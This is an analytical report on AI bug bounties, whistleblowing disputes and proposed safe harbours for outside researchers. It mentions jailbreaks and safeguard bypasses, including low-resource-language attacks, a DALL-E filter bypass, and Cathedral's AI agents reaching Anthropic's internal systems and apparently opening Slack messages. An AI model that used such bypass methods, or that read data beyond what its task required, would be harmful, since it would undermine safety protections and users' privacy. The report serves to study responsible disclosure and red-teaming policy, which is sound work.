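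A prompt that got a model to answer a whole set of questions about biological weapons could still win a prize in OpenAI's private bounty or Anthropic's invitation-only one. The companies pay for answers their models are supposed to refuse, but only on a subject they have chosen and from people they have admitted.

#### The biased advice

The salary advice has the weakest claim to a bounty. A single answer that suggests $68,000 to a woman looks reasonable, and the problem appears only when someone compares many answers. But it could affect far more people than the data leak, because it can do harm without an attack.

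Someone who finds a biased answer is probably free to publish it at once. The public bounties' confidentiality duties cover vulnerabilities, and these companies have mostly decided that biased answers don't count as vulnerabilities for this purpose. The critics' complaint about silence therefore applies best to the flaws that companies pay for. People who find excluded flaws keep control of publication, but they get no reward and have less assurance that anyone will respond.

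### The flood of AI-written reports

In 2026 bounties also had trouble with AI-generated reports. Anyone could ask an AI model to search a program for flaws and write a convincing report, whether or not the flaw was real. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, and a maintainer might need two to eight hours for each.

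If a review takes *h* hours and a share *v* of the reports describe real flaws, the reviewers spend

*h* / *v*

hours for every real flaw they confirm. At five hours per report, that comes to 20 hours if one report in four is real, and 100 hours if only one in 20 is. A single batch of 200 reports would take one person 25 full working weeks. A genuine warning may sit somewhere in that pile, and the delay leaves its finder waiting and the users exposed.

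Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended curl's bug bounty in January. HackerOne later paused submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty because AI was producing reports faster than recipients could assess them and fix the bugs, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

#### Google closes one door

Google had paid for reports of flaws in its open-source software, such as the programming language Go, since August 2022. Payments ranged from $100 to $31,337, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. In March 2026, Google said the programme was receiving a "massive surge" of AI-generated reports. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others pointed to real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. Google asked for stronger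 proof in some cases and stopped paying for some minor flaws, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bug bounty. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google still reviews earlier reports and accepts new ones about its software supply chain, the systems through which it builds and distributes code. Reports of flaws closely linked to its cloud or AI products go to separate bounties. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

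In the meantime, Google suggests its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source code. Paying for repairs could reduce the burden on staff, because contributors do some of the work. The program is less useful to someone who can show that a flaw is dangerous but doesn't know the code well enough to fix it.

False reports may be only part of Google's problem. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says that Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and that this affects how it handles Android repairs. GrapheneOS is a critic and can't see Google's internal queue, but its account is plausible. Keverenge notes that one of Google's agents has found more than 500 flaws in the company's web applications. Stricter rules for outsiders won't reduce the number of real flaws that need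 fixing.

Despite the freeze, Google is still funding bounties, but it is shifting the money towards difficult flaws that AI tools are less likely to find. In May it raised the top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut standard rewards for Chrome. It also expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

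#### GitHub splits its bounty

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, instead divided its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one with higher rewards and faster answers. The change applies to reports made from 27 July 2026. In an earlier post, GitHub had partly welcomed the new tools because more people could now look for real flaws.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited reward |
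| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for an invitation to GitHub's private bounty with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. These criteria are clearer than those for most private bounties. Newcomers who haven't reached HackerOne's quality threshold can submit up to four reports while they build a record. But GitHub pays a newcomer with one excellent finding a third of what it would pay an established researcher for the same flaw, even though the finding is equally useful to it.

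#### OpenAI pays more

OpenAI, by contrast, raised its ordinary rewards in November 2026. It had already raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, as ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and made up the difference on bounties from the previous 30 days.

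Its stated aim was to encourage independent researchers and responsible disclosure. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the threat behind this aim, which is that attackers can now use agents built on freely available models for long hacking operations. On 2 November OpenAI also announced that Cathedral would help test its defences. Cathedral is a security company whose dispute with Anthropic had become public in October.

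To attract good reports, OpenAI pays a multiple of the base reward to finders who supply a reliable demonstration, which could discourage people from submitting unchecked AI-written reports. Its new loyalty scheme, whose bonuses rise over five levels, may also discourage researchers near the top from arguing publicly with OpenAI, because they have more to lose. External assessors that hope to test the next model are in a similar position.

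### Whether model behaviour can fit a bounty

Workload explains Google's freeze, but not why companies first excluded model behaviour from their bounties. OpenAI and Google had excluded it by 2023, before the surge in AI-written reports, and Google's freeze doesn't affect its AI programme.

Vendors reasonably argue that flaws in a model's behavior are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. Engineers can often close a hole in a website with one change and then check that the attack fails. If they block one wording of a jailbreak, another may still work, and retraining the model can change its answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 rules that such problems often need "substantial research and a broader approach". It also promised credit only for reports that led to a change in code or configuration, which suits login bugs much better than model bias.

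The volume of reports would also be a problem. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 reports a bad answer each month in the hope of a reward. Reviewing those 5,000 reports at two hours each would take about 60 full-time reviewers, many of whom would disagree with the user about whether the answer was wrong.

But these difficulties don't rule out bounties for every kind of bad answer, as the private biology contests show. A company could also set a clear test for the salary advice. A finder would send the same question in pairs, with only the applicant's sex changed, and measure the difference between the two suggested salaries. Suppose that women get suggestions $2,000 lower on average, and that the difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of $8,000. One pair would prove nothing. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the average is

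$8,000 / √*n*

so 400 pairs give a standard error of $400 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly $1,200 to $2,800. The company's staff could repeat the test and confirm the gap, even if they needed months to close it.

Twitter set a precedent in 2021 with a bias bounty on the program that cropped its users' pictures. It paid the winner $3,500 for showing that the program favoured faces that looked young, slim and light-skinned. That short contest covered one narrow program, and a chatbot that answers questions on every subject would be much harder to cover. A company could start with a few areas, such as salary, credit and medical advice, and pay for confirmed findings without waiting for a fix.

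### What an unpaid report loses

The finder of an excluded flaw usually misses out on public credit as well as money. When OpenAI publishes a confirmed software flaw, it credits the reporter on request, including in the flaw's CVE entry. CVE is a public catalogue that gives each security flaw its own number, so customers and journalists can look up what went wrong. Someone who reports biased advice through a feedback form normally gets no such entry, and outsiders can't tell how many similar complaints the company received.

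Limits on volume can have the same effect if a company closes a channel and offers nothing in its place. Google has avoided the worst of this by keeping related programmes open and setting a date for an update, and GitHub has done so by leaving newcomers a way to take part. Both have aimed their restrictions narrowly at the problem they describe. A company that refuses to pay for reports of model behaviour could likewise keep a public record of how many it receives in each category, the share its staff confirmed, and what they changed.

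## People who went public: employees, invited testers and outside hackers

Some people who find a problem at an AI company don't accept its terms for reporting it. They post an open letter, talk to journalists or write to a regulator. The company often replies that they broke a rule, and the argument that follows mixes three questions:

- Was the claim true?
- Was the person allowed to get the evidence, or use their access, in that way?
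- Was it right to publish?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A hacker can be right that a company left its data exposed, even if he broke the bounty's rules to find out. A true finding can also be published so early and in so much detail that attackers use it before the company fixes the flaw, even when the person who published it followed every rule. In four disputes between 2023 and 2026, the companies had a good case on some of these questions and a poor one on others.

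### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the week Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the stake in the company they had already earned (Piper, quoted in Willison, 2024). This equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

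The agreement contained a nondisclosure clause, which protects information such as how a model works, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even if it is based entirely on public facts. OpenAI had good reasons to protect its secrets, but a former employee can say that a company rushes its safety tests without revealing any secrets.

Former staff are among the few people who can compare what a company says about its tests with what it did. The people who described the rushed tests of GPT-4o stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later criticised the industry's rush under his own name, left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement and expected to lose his equity.

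Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X the day after Piper's report. "We have never clawed back anyone's vested equity," he wrote, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. But he confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said he hadn't known about it and apologised.

Altman's defence may well be true, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former employee held $2 million of vested equity and thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it if she criticised the company. One critical interview would then have had an expected cost of $100,000. Even if the real chance was zero, she could not have known that, because OpenAI's promise not to use the clause came only after the clause became public.

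It is less clear whether Altman knew. Vox published company documents on 22 May, including incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023, and quoted an employment lawyer who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed another document, quoted by mhlakhani (2024), notifying departing employees that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units.

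Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the documents suggest that Altman did know. He is certainly responsible, since he signed papers that gave the company this power. But his signature is weaker evidence that he had read and remembered the clause, because chief executives sign many long documents.

OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms also bound the company.

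The people who gave Vox the documents may have broken a contract with OpenAI. But publishing them did no visible harm to anyone's safety, because a severance agreement doesn't help anyone attack a model. Readers learned why so few former employees had criticised the company, and OpenAI changed its terms within about a week.

The agreements were real, but they don't prove everything former employees alleged about safety. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for more freedom to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter. In the accompanying *New York Times* article, Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some staff believed Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, but later reversed itself and told the newspaper that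 Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model. Platformer was right to ask for specific claims, but outsiders could not check this one until Microsoft corrected its account.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI's changes in May concerned public criticism of the company. A complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, was about the narrower question of whether employees could speak privately to the government.

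The complaint became public in mid-July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that a letter to the SEC's chair, dated 1 July, was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive government whistleblower rewards. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the letter asked the commissioners to investigate the earlier agreements and to review what OpenAI was doing about them.

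OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process. But an employee who has signed a contract requiring the company's consent may not know that a separate policy overrides it, and one who fears losing her savings will probably follow the stricter of the two.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a longtime critic of restrictive NDAs, obtained the whistleblowers' letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August, concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" (Grassley, 2024). KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) goes further, calling the agreements illegal. KKC is a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so this is an advocate's view of an allegation. The SEC does not appear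 to have published any finding against OpenAI.

Reporting a problem to a regulator gives a company less reason to object than any other form of disclosure, because the regulator can keep trade secrets confidential and check claims before anyone repeats them. A company that blocks reports to regulators also makes its employees more likely to go to a newspaper, where it has much less control over what is published.

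### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 in his own time, without a contract to test it. In early December 2023, he reported a way to bypass its safeguards. Microsoft, which uses DALL-E 3 in its own products, told him to report it to OpenAI.

On 14 December Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model until it was safer. According to Jones, Microsoft's legal department told him, through his manager, to delete it immediately. He did, and he said the lawyers never explained why. On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state. The technology news site GeekWire published his account. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift had spread online a few days earlier, and Jones cited them as an example of the abuse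 he feared.

Microsoft cited its reporting procedure and said it had recommended its internal channels so that staff could check his concerns before he made them public. It didn't accuse him of stealing secrets. Asking an employee to report internally first is sensible, because readers may give his claims more weight if he works for the company, and he may accidentally reveal something he learned on the job.

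Both companies also denied the finding. OpenAI said it investigated the report as soon as it received it on 1 December and confirmed that the technique did not get past its safety systems. Microsoft said the same of its image generators.

These replies aren't very consistent. If the technique didn't work, publishing it might have misled people or embarrassed Microsoft, but it could not have helped an attacker. A vendor that thinks there is nothing to repair also has no grounds to ask a finder to wait for a repair. Microsoft could still object to an employee making false claims about a partner's product, but then it needed to show him why he was wrong. By his account, it did not do so before having the letter removed.

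In March, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. This time he focused on Copilot Designer, the Microsoft product built on DALL-E 3. He told CNBC that ordinary prompts could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

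CNBC's reporters also generated similar images. Within days, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts in CNBC's report, though others still produced violent pictures. These results are good evidence for what Jones said in March, but they don't prove that his technique from December worked. If a filter isn't designed to catch a certain kind of picture, users can generate it without a bypass. Microsoft could therefore have been right that Jones hadn't bypassed its filters, even if its product generated images it shouldn't have.

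Jones's method is easy to defend because he typed prompts into a product that anyone could use. He also tried to report the problem privately each time before going public. His case shows that private reporting is difficult when one company builds a model and another sells it. Microsoft could refer him to OpenAI because the model was OpenAI's, but OpenAI had no control over Microsoft's filters or its app's age rating. A useful reporting channel would let the seller accept the report and take it up with the developer.

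Nor would a bounty have helped him much, since Microsoft's Copilot programme normally pays nothing for the kind of content he found in March.

### The artists who opened Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put a tool on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and code. It let anyone make videos with Sora using the artists' access. OpenAI shut the tool down after about three hours and paused access for all the early testers.

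The artists explained in an open letter that OpenAI had invited them as testers, red-teamers and creative partners, but that they now believed it was using them for publicity. They wrote that hundreds of people were looking for bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while a few would be chosen through a competition to have their films shown, for little money. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing any video.

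OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists had no obligation to give feedback or use the tool. It said they got free access and that it would keep supporting artists with grants and events. A spokesperson added that the artists only had to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private during development.

Calling the work "voluntary" fairly answers anyone who thinks the artists were forced to do it. Many artists would probably accept the same exchange gladly, since early access to a new tool can be worth more to them than a small fee. But that answer doesn't address approval, which affects people who never joined the programme.

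To see why, suppose that testers make 1,000 videos and 200 of them have obvious faults, such as a hand that melts into a cup. OpenAI approves 90% of the good videos and 30% of the faulty ones. The public then sees 720 good videos and 60 faulty ones, so the share with faults appears to be

60 / (720 + 60) = 7.7%

when it is really 20%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI may have approved nearly everything. Nobody outside the programme could tell, however, and viewers might take the videos as artists' free choices. Telling them that OpenAI approved each one would have solved much of this problem.

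OpenAI did have reasons to review clips before they were made public. An unreleased video model can make convincing fakes of real people, and a shocking clip might spread before the safeguards were ready. These risks support blocking dangerous clips, but they don't support blocking clips just because they are ugly.

OpenAI has the better case on method. It had given selected people access to the tool, and they opened it to everyone without permission. The new users hadn't agreed to any terms, and OpenAI hadn't yet chosen to let them in. The artists' evidence was the terms of the programme, so they could have proved their claims by publishing the letter alone.

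The testers who opened the tool might answer that far fewer people would have read the letter otherwise, which is probably true. But opening it also led to hundreds of testers losing access for a time, including any who were happy with the arrangement. So the letter was justified but opening the tool wasn't, even though both appeared on the same page at the same time.

The dispute led to no obvious change in the terms. Less than two weeks later, on 9 December, OpenAI released a version of Sora to paying customers. Once customers could make and share their own videos, the approval of testers' videos no longer mattered much.

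### Cathedral and Anthropic

Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, founded the cybersecurity startup Cathedral in 2026. In October, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems. *The Washington Post* reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October.

*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the draft said the agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents went through software that other companies supply to Anthropic and did not break into Claude itself.

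#### What each side agrees on

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. The data in those systems included business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. The company said that Cathedral had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

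So the main finding is true. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because one would expect a human resources system to contain salaries and job offers. Each company chose the details that suited it, with Cathedral listing the most private things within reach and Anthropic listing the most valuable things that were out of reach.

Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. If so, the figure of "under 12 hours" covers only the route that worked. Defenders should still worry about a 12-hour route, since an attacker needs only one, but an estimate of how hard Anthropic is to hack should include the failed days too.

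An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off the access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. The word "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest or flagged it only later.

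Anthropic said that Cathedral had overstated the intrusion's risk to national security. An unnamed Trump administration official agreed with Cathedral, reasoning that if a new startup could do this, Chinese hackers might soon be able to as well. That is plausible but speculative, and access to sales records doesn't show that anyone could have gone on to steal a model.

#### Whether Cathedral kept to the rules

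Cathedral worked under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. According to Chowdhary (2026), *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all its testing, but Cathedral says that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, as good research practice requires.

Both statements could be true, because one is about what Cathedral reported and the other is about what it opened. The bounty rules Anthropic published in May cover both, though they may have changed by October. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as "minimally required" to prove it exists. They must not intentionally access the content of communications or keep any data, and they must report anything they access by accident.

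Cathedral's account seems to conflict with the rule on communications. Chowdhary writes that the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, which is hard to know without reading at least some of them. A researcher can often prove access more discreetly, for example by recording a folder's name without opening it. But a company may dismiss folder names as weak evidence, which gives researchers a reason to open something.

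Agents make this rule harder to apply. The person who starts one may not know what it will open, and it can read thousands of messages before anyone looks at its log. Cathedral could call that access accidental. Anthropic could reply that anyone who sends an agent into a company's systems should expect it to read what it finds. That argument seems stronger, since the operator can set limits in advance.

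Anthropic's complaint about undisclosed testing is hard to judge without details. If Cathedral opened records and left them out of its report, it broke the May rules. If Anthropic meant only the days of unsuccessful attacks, its complaint is weaker, because those rules don't plainly require a researcher to list every failed attempt. A complete log of what the agents did, checked by someone both companies trust, would probably settle the matter.

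It is also unclear whether the software was in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded systems that service providers own or run, even those under an Anthropic web address, and told researchers to follow the providers' own rules. A version of the policy on HackerOne repeated this exclusion. But Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 omit the exclusion and offer a discretionary $100 for flaws that another company repairs with Anthropic's help, so Anthropic evidently expected some such reports.

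Such an exclusion is partly a legal matter, since Anthropic can promise not to sue researchers who test its own systems but can't make that promise on a supplier's behalf. The exclusion still leaves a gap in what outsiders may test, because attackers can target software no matter who owns it. Anthropic chose its suppliers and stored its staff's salary data in their products, and it remains responsible for that choice even if the flaw is a supplier's.

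#### Whether Cathedral should have published

Neither company appears to have said whether Cathedral had the written confirmation that Anthropic's May rules required before any disclosure. If it didn't, Cathedral broke the rules by going to a newspaper.

The content of the disclosure was fairly safe because Anthropic had already cut off the access and press reports didn't name the suppliers or describe the flaws. Leaving out those details protected other customers of the same software from copycats, but it also meant they couldn't tell whether they were exposed. As a result, most of them couldn't learn what to fix from what Cathedral called a "wake-up call for every company in America."

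Cathedral had its own reasons to want attention. It sells AI-driven security, mainly for military use, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. One founder, Gavin Kliger, had been chief data officer at the Pentagon and was reportedly involved in its falling-out with Anthropic. These interests are good reasons to doubt the larger claims about national security, but they cast little doubt on the intrusion, which Anthropic confirmed against its own interest.

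The accusation of rule-breaking didn't shut Cathedral out of the industry, since its work for OpenAI was announced only a week later.

### What each answer should decide

The evidence supports different verdicts on the three questions, sometimes within one dispute.

| Dispute | Was it true? | Was the method allowed? | Was publication justified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Yes; Altman confirmed the clause | Perhaps not, under the agreements themselves | Yes |
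| Jones and Microsoft | Disputed for the December technique; yes for the March images | Yes | Yes, on the public evidence |
| Artists and Sora | Mostly; OpenAI didn't deny unpaid testing or approval | No | Yes for the letter, no for opening the tool |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Yes for the access; disputed for its importance | Unresolved | Defensible in content, though it may have broken a rule |

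A company should repair a real flaw even if the finder broke every rule, because its users are exposed either way. Anthropic did this when it cut off Cathedral's access and argued about conduct separately. The penalty for breaking a rule should depend on what the person did and the harm it caused, not on how embarrassing the finding was. A correct finding doesn't excuse needless harm, such as reading colleagues' private messages when a folder name would have been enough.

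Whether to publish depends heavily on what the company will do if the finder stays silent. Let *r* be the chance on any day that an attacker discovers the flaw, and *T* the number of days until the company repairs it. The chance that an attacker finds it in time is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If *r* is 0.2% and the company takes 90 days when nobody hurries it, the chance is 16.5%. A public warning that leaves out the method might double *r* to 0.4%, because attackers would know there is something to look for. If the warning also makes the company finish in ten days, the chance falls to 3.9%. But if the company would have finished in ten days anyway, the warning nearly doubles the chance, from 2% to 3.9%.

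This argument for publication is strongest when a company has denied the problem or stopped answering, as Jones believed Microsoft had. It is a weaker defence for Cathedral, because Anthropic had already acted. It hardly applies to the exit agreements or the artists' letter, because neither gave an attacker anything to use. The company's main interest in those two cases was its reputation, which is a poor reason to keep people quiet about how it treats its critics and testers.

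Finders are bad judges of *T* because they can't see the repair work. Companies can see it, but they benefit from delay and usually write the rules. Under its May terms, Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise not to take legal action depends on that decision. Cathedral has raised $160 million and can pay lawyers to argue about what "minimally required" means. A graduate student facing the same accusation probably couldn't, and might reasonably decide not to test the company's systems.

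## The proposal to protect uninvited researchers

In March 2024, 23 researchers argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) that AI companies' own rules were discouraging outsiders from testing their systems. When a graduate student decides not to test a system, nobody hears about it because there is no ban or lawsuit, and any flaw she might have found stays in place. The researchers asked the companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and account bans.

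The proposal concerns people who test a released model without an invitation, through the same website or programming interface as any customer. To prevent misuse, companies' terms of service forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards or to generate material such as hate speech. These rules also forbid a researcher's tests, because she can't find out whether a safeguard works without trying to get past it. The company can close her account, which she may need for other research.

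Companies can reply that serious researchers should apply to their access programmes. OpenAI, for example, gave $1.25 million in credits for its models to a US government pilot that supports AI research, according to *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported. Credits help because large automated tests are expensive.

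The drawback is that the company chooses the researchers. Longpre and colleagues report that applicants may never get an answer, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. Harrington and Vermeulen add that a company can favour research that suits its priorities or is less of a threat to its business. Anthropic also gave credits to the government pilot, but not for research on model safety.

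### What the companies' rules allowed in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies. They also knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at four of them.

| Company | Known suspensions | Safe harbour | Appeals process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Security research; widened in January 2024 to include "academic model safety research" | Yes |
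| Google | None reported | None | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Security research only, with good faith at Anthropic's sole discretion | No |
| Inflection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Meta | None reported | Security and privacy flaws only, at Meta's sole discretion | No |
| Midjourney | Yes, the most | None | Yes |
| Cohere | None reported | No legal promise, but it allowed stress tests if users reported the harmful results | No |

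OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the paper, though Longpre and colleagues thought the new wording left some doubt about what it covered. Meta's model Llama 2 was easier to test because anyone could download it and attack it on their own computer, where Meta had no account to suspend.

The best-documented suspensions are those of Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper. He showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce pictures very close to copyrighted ones. Midjourney banned him, and he opened two more accounts to finish the work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept his subscription fees. Midjourney had an appeals process, but Longpre and colleagues cite his case as one where a researcher had no opportunity to appeal. The company's terms also warned that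 if a user's knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

This evidence shows more clearly what the rules permit than how often companies enforce them. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity. They described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates were quite low overall. But Longpre and colleagues talked only to people who had chosen to do this research, so their sample left out anyone the rules had scared off, as they acknowledge.

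The paper gives no example of an AI company suing someone for good-faith testing of a model. Its nearest example is OpenAI's response to a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI made that allegation in its own defence, so it is weak evidence that the company would sue a researcher. The argument for protection from lawsuits therefore rests mostly on what companies could do, whereas the argument for protecting accounts is based on actual bans.

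More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that accompanied the paper and asked for the same protections. In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who co-wrote the paper, said almost a year later in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that few had kept this promise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Six people who co-wrote the paper also wrote the brief, drawing on their 2024 review, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

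### A promise not to sue

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot that refuses in English to explain how to make a nerve agent will explain it in Zulu. Other researchers have already jailbroken GPT-4 by using languages with relatively little training text. She has an ordinary paid account and plans to send 2,000 prompts over three weeks.

A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue a researcher for testing its model. Under the wording Longpre and colleagues suggest, the company treats her work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It also promises not to sue her under a copyright law that bans breaking digital locks, and waives any of its terms that would forbid her test. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith.

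In return for protection, the researcher must report any flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. She must leave other people's data alone. If the chatbot reveals some by accident, she must stop, report it and delete her copies.

The promise gives a researcher little protection if the company alone decides whether she followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues consider an outside check on that decision the most important condition, and they want researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court. Anthropic still reserved the decision for itself in its May 2026 bounty rules, which is one reason the Cathedral dispute was hard to settle.

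Her legal risk without the promise is uncertain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to information don't break the hacking law just by using their access for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen infer that someone who sends prompts through an ordinary account is arguably only breaching a contract, but they still think the uncertainty deters researchers. A ban might weaken the argument that she only breached a contract, since the company would then have told her to stay out.

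Even with a legal safe harbour, a company can close a researcher's account after 40 prompts, which stops her from finishing the test. The safe harbour also can't protect her from criminal prosecution. This matters more for image generators, because in some places knowingly generating certain images is a crime, whatever the reason. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy concerns security flaws, and a dangerous answer in Zulu may not count as one. One company's promise also doesn't bind its competitors, so she needs three more promises to try the same prompts on three competitors' chatbots.

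### A promise not to ban

A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, even when the results could embarrass it, and to restore accounts it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this, both involving people outside the company.

Under the first, a university, government body or nonprofit approves researchers before they start. It gives each one a key, a code that identifies her requests to the company, and takes responsibility for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Using such a partner would save the company some work, because the partner would read the applications. But if the company chooses only a few friendly partners, it will still have indirect control over who gets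 access.

The second way leaves the company more control. The researcher registers her plan in advance, including her affiliation, her account, the dates and the forbidden subjects she will ask about. If the company's monitors flag her questions about nerve agents, for example, its staff look up her registration and check that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her prompts fit the plan and that she has followed the disclosure rules.

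If staff still have concerns, they can suspend her and contact her supervisor. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who might have 30 days to decide. Her test was supposed to take three weeks, so even a successful appeal could come after the test should have ended. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a faster appeals route for researchers, which would help with short projects.

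Registration also fits poorly with how red-teaming works. If a chatbot refuses a tester's questions about nerve agents but seems oddly willing to discuss explosives, a good tester will follow that lead. She could then lose the protection if her registered plan doesn't mention explosives. She could register a very broad plan, but the company would then find it harder to tell her from an attacker who had done the same.

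A technical safe harbour alone doesn't stop the company from suing a researcher once she publishes. Even with legal protection as well, she would have only a customer's access to the product, and the company may change the model during her test.

Companies can relax their bans when they want to. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models for a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the organisers used interfaces designed not to ban people for inappropriate prompts. The event had secure laptops and a process for disclosing flaws, so the companies took less risk than they would with strangers working from home.

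### Attackers, fast bans and dangerous findings

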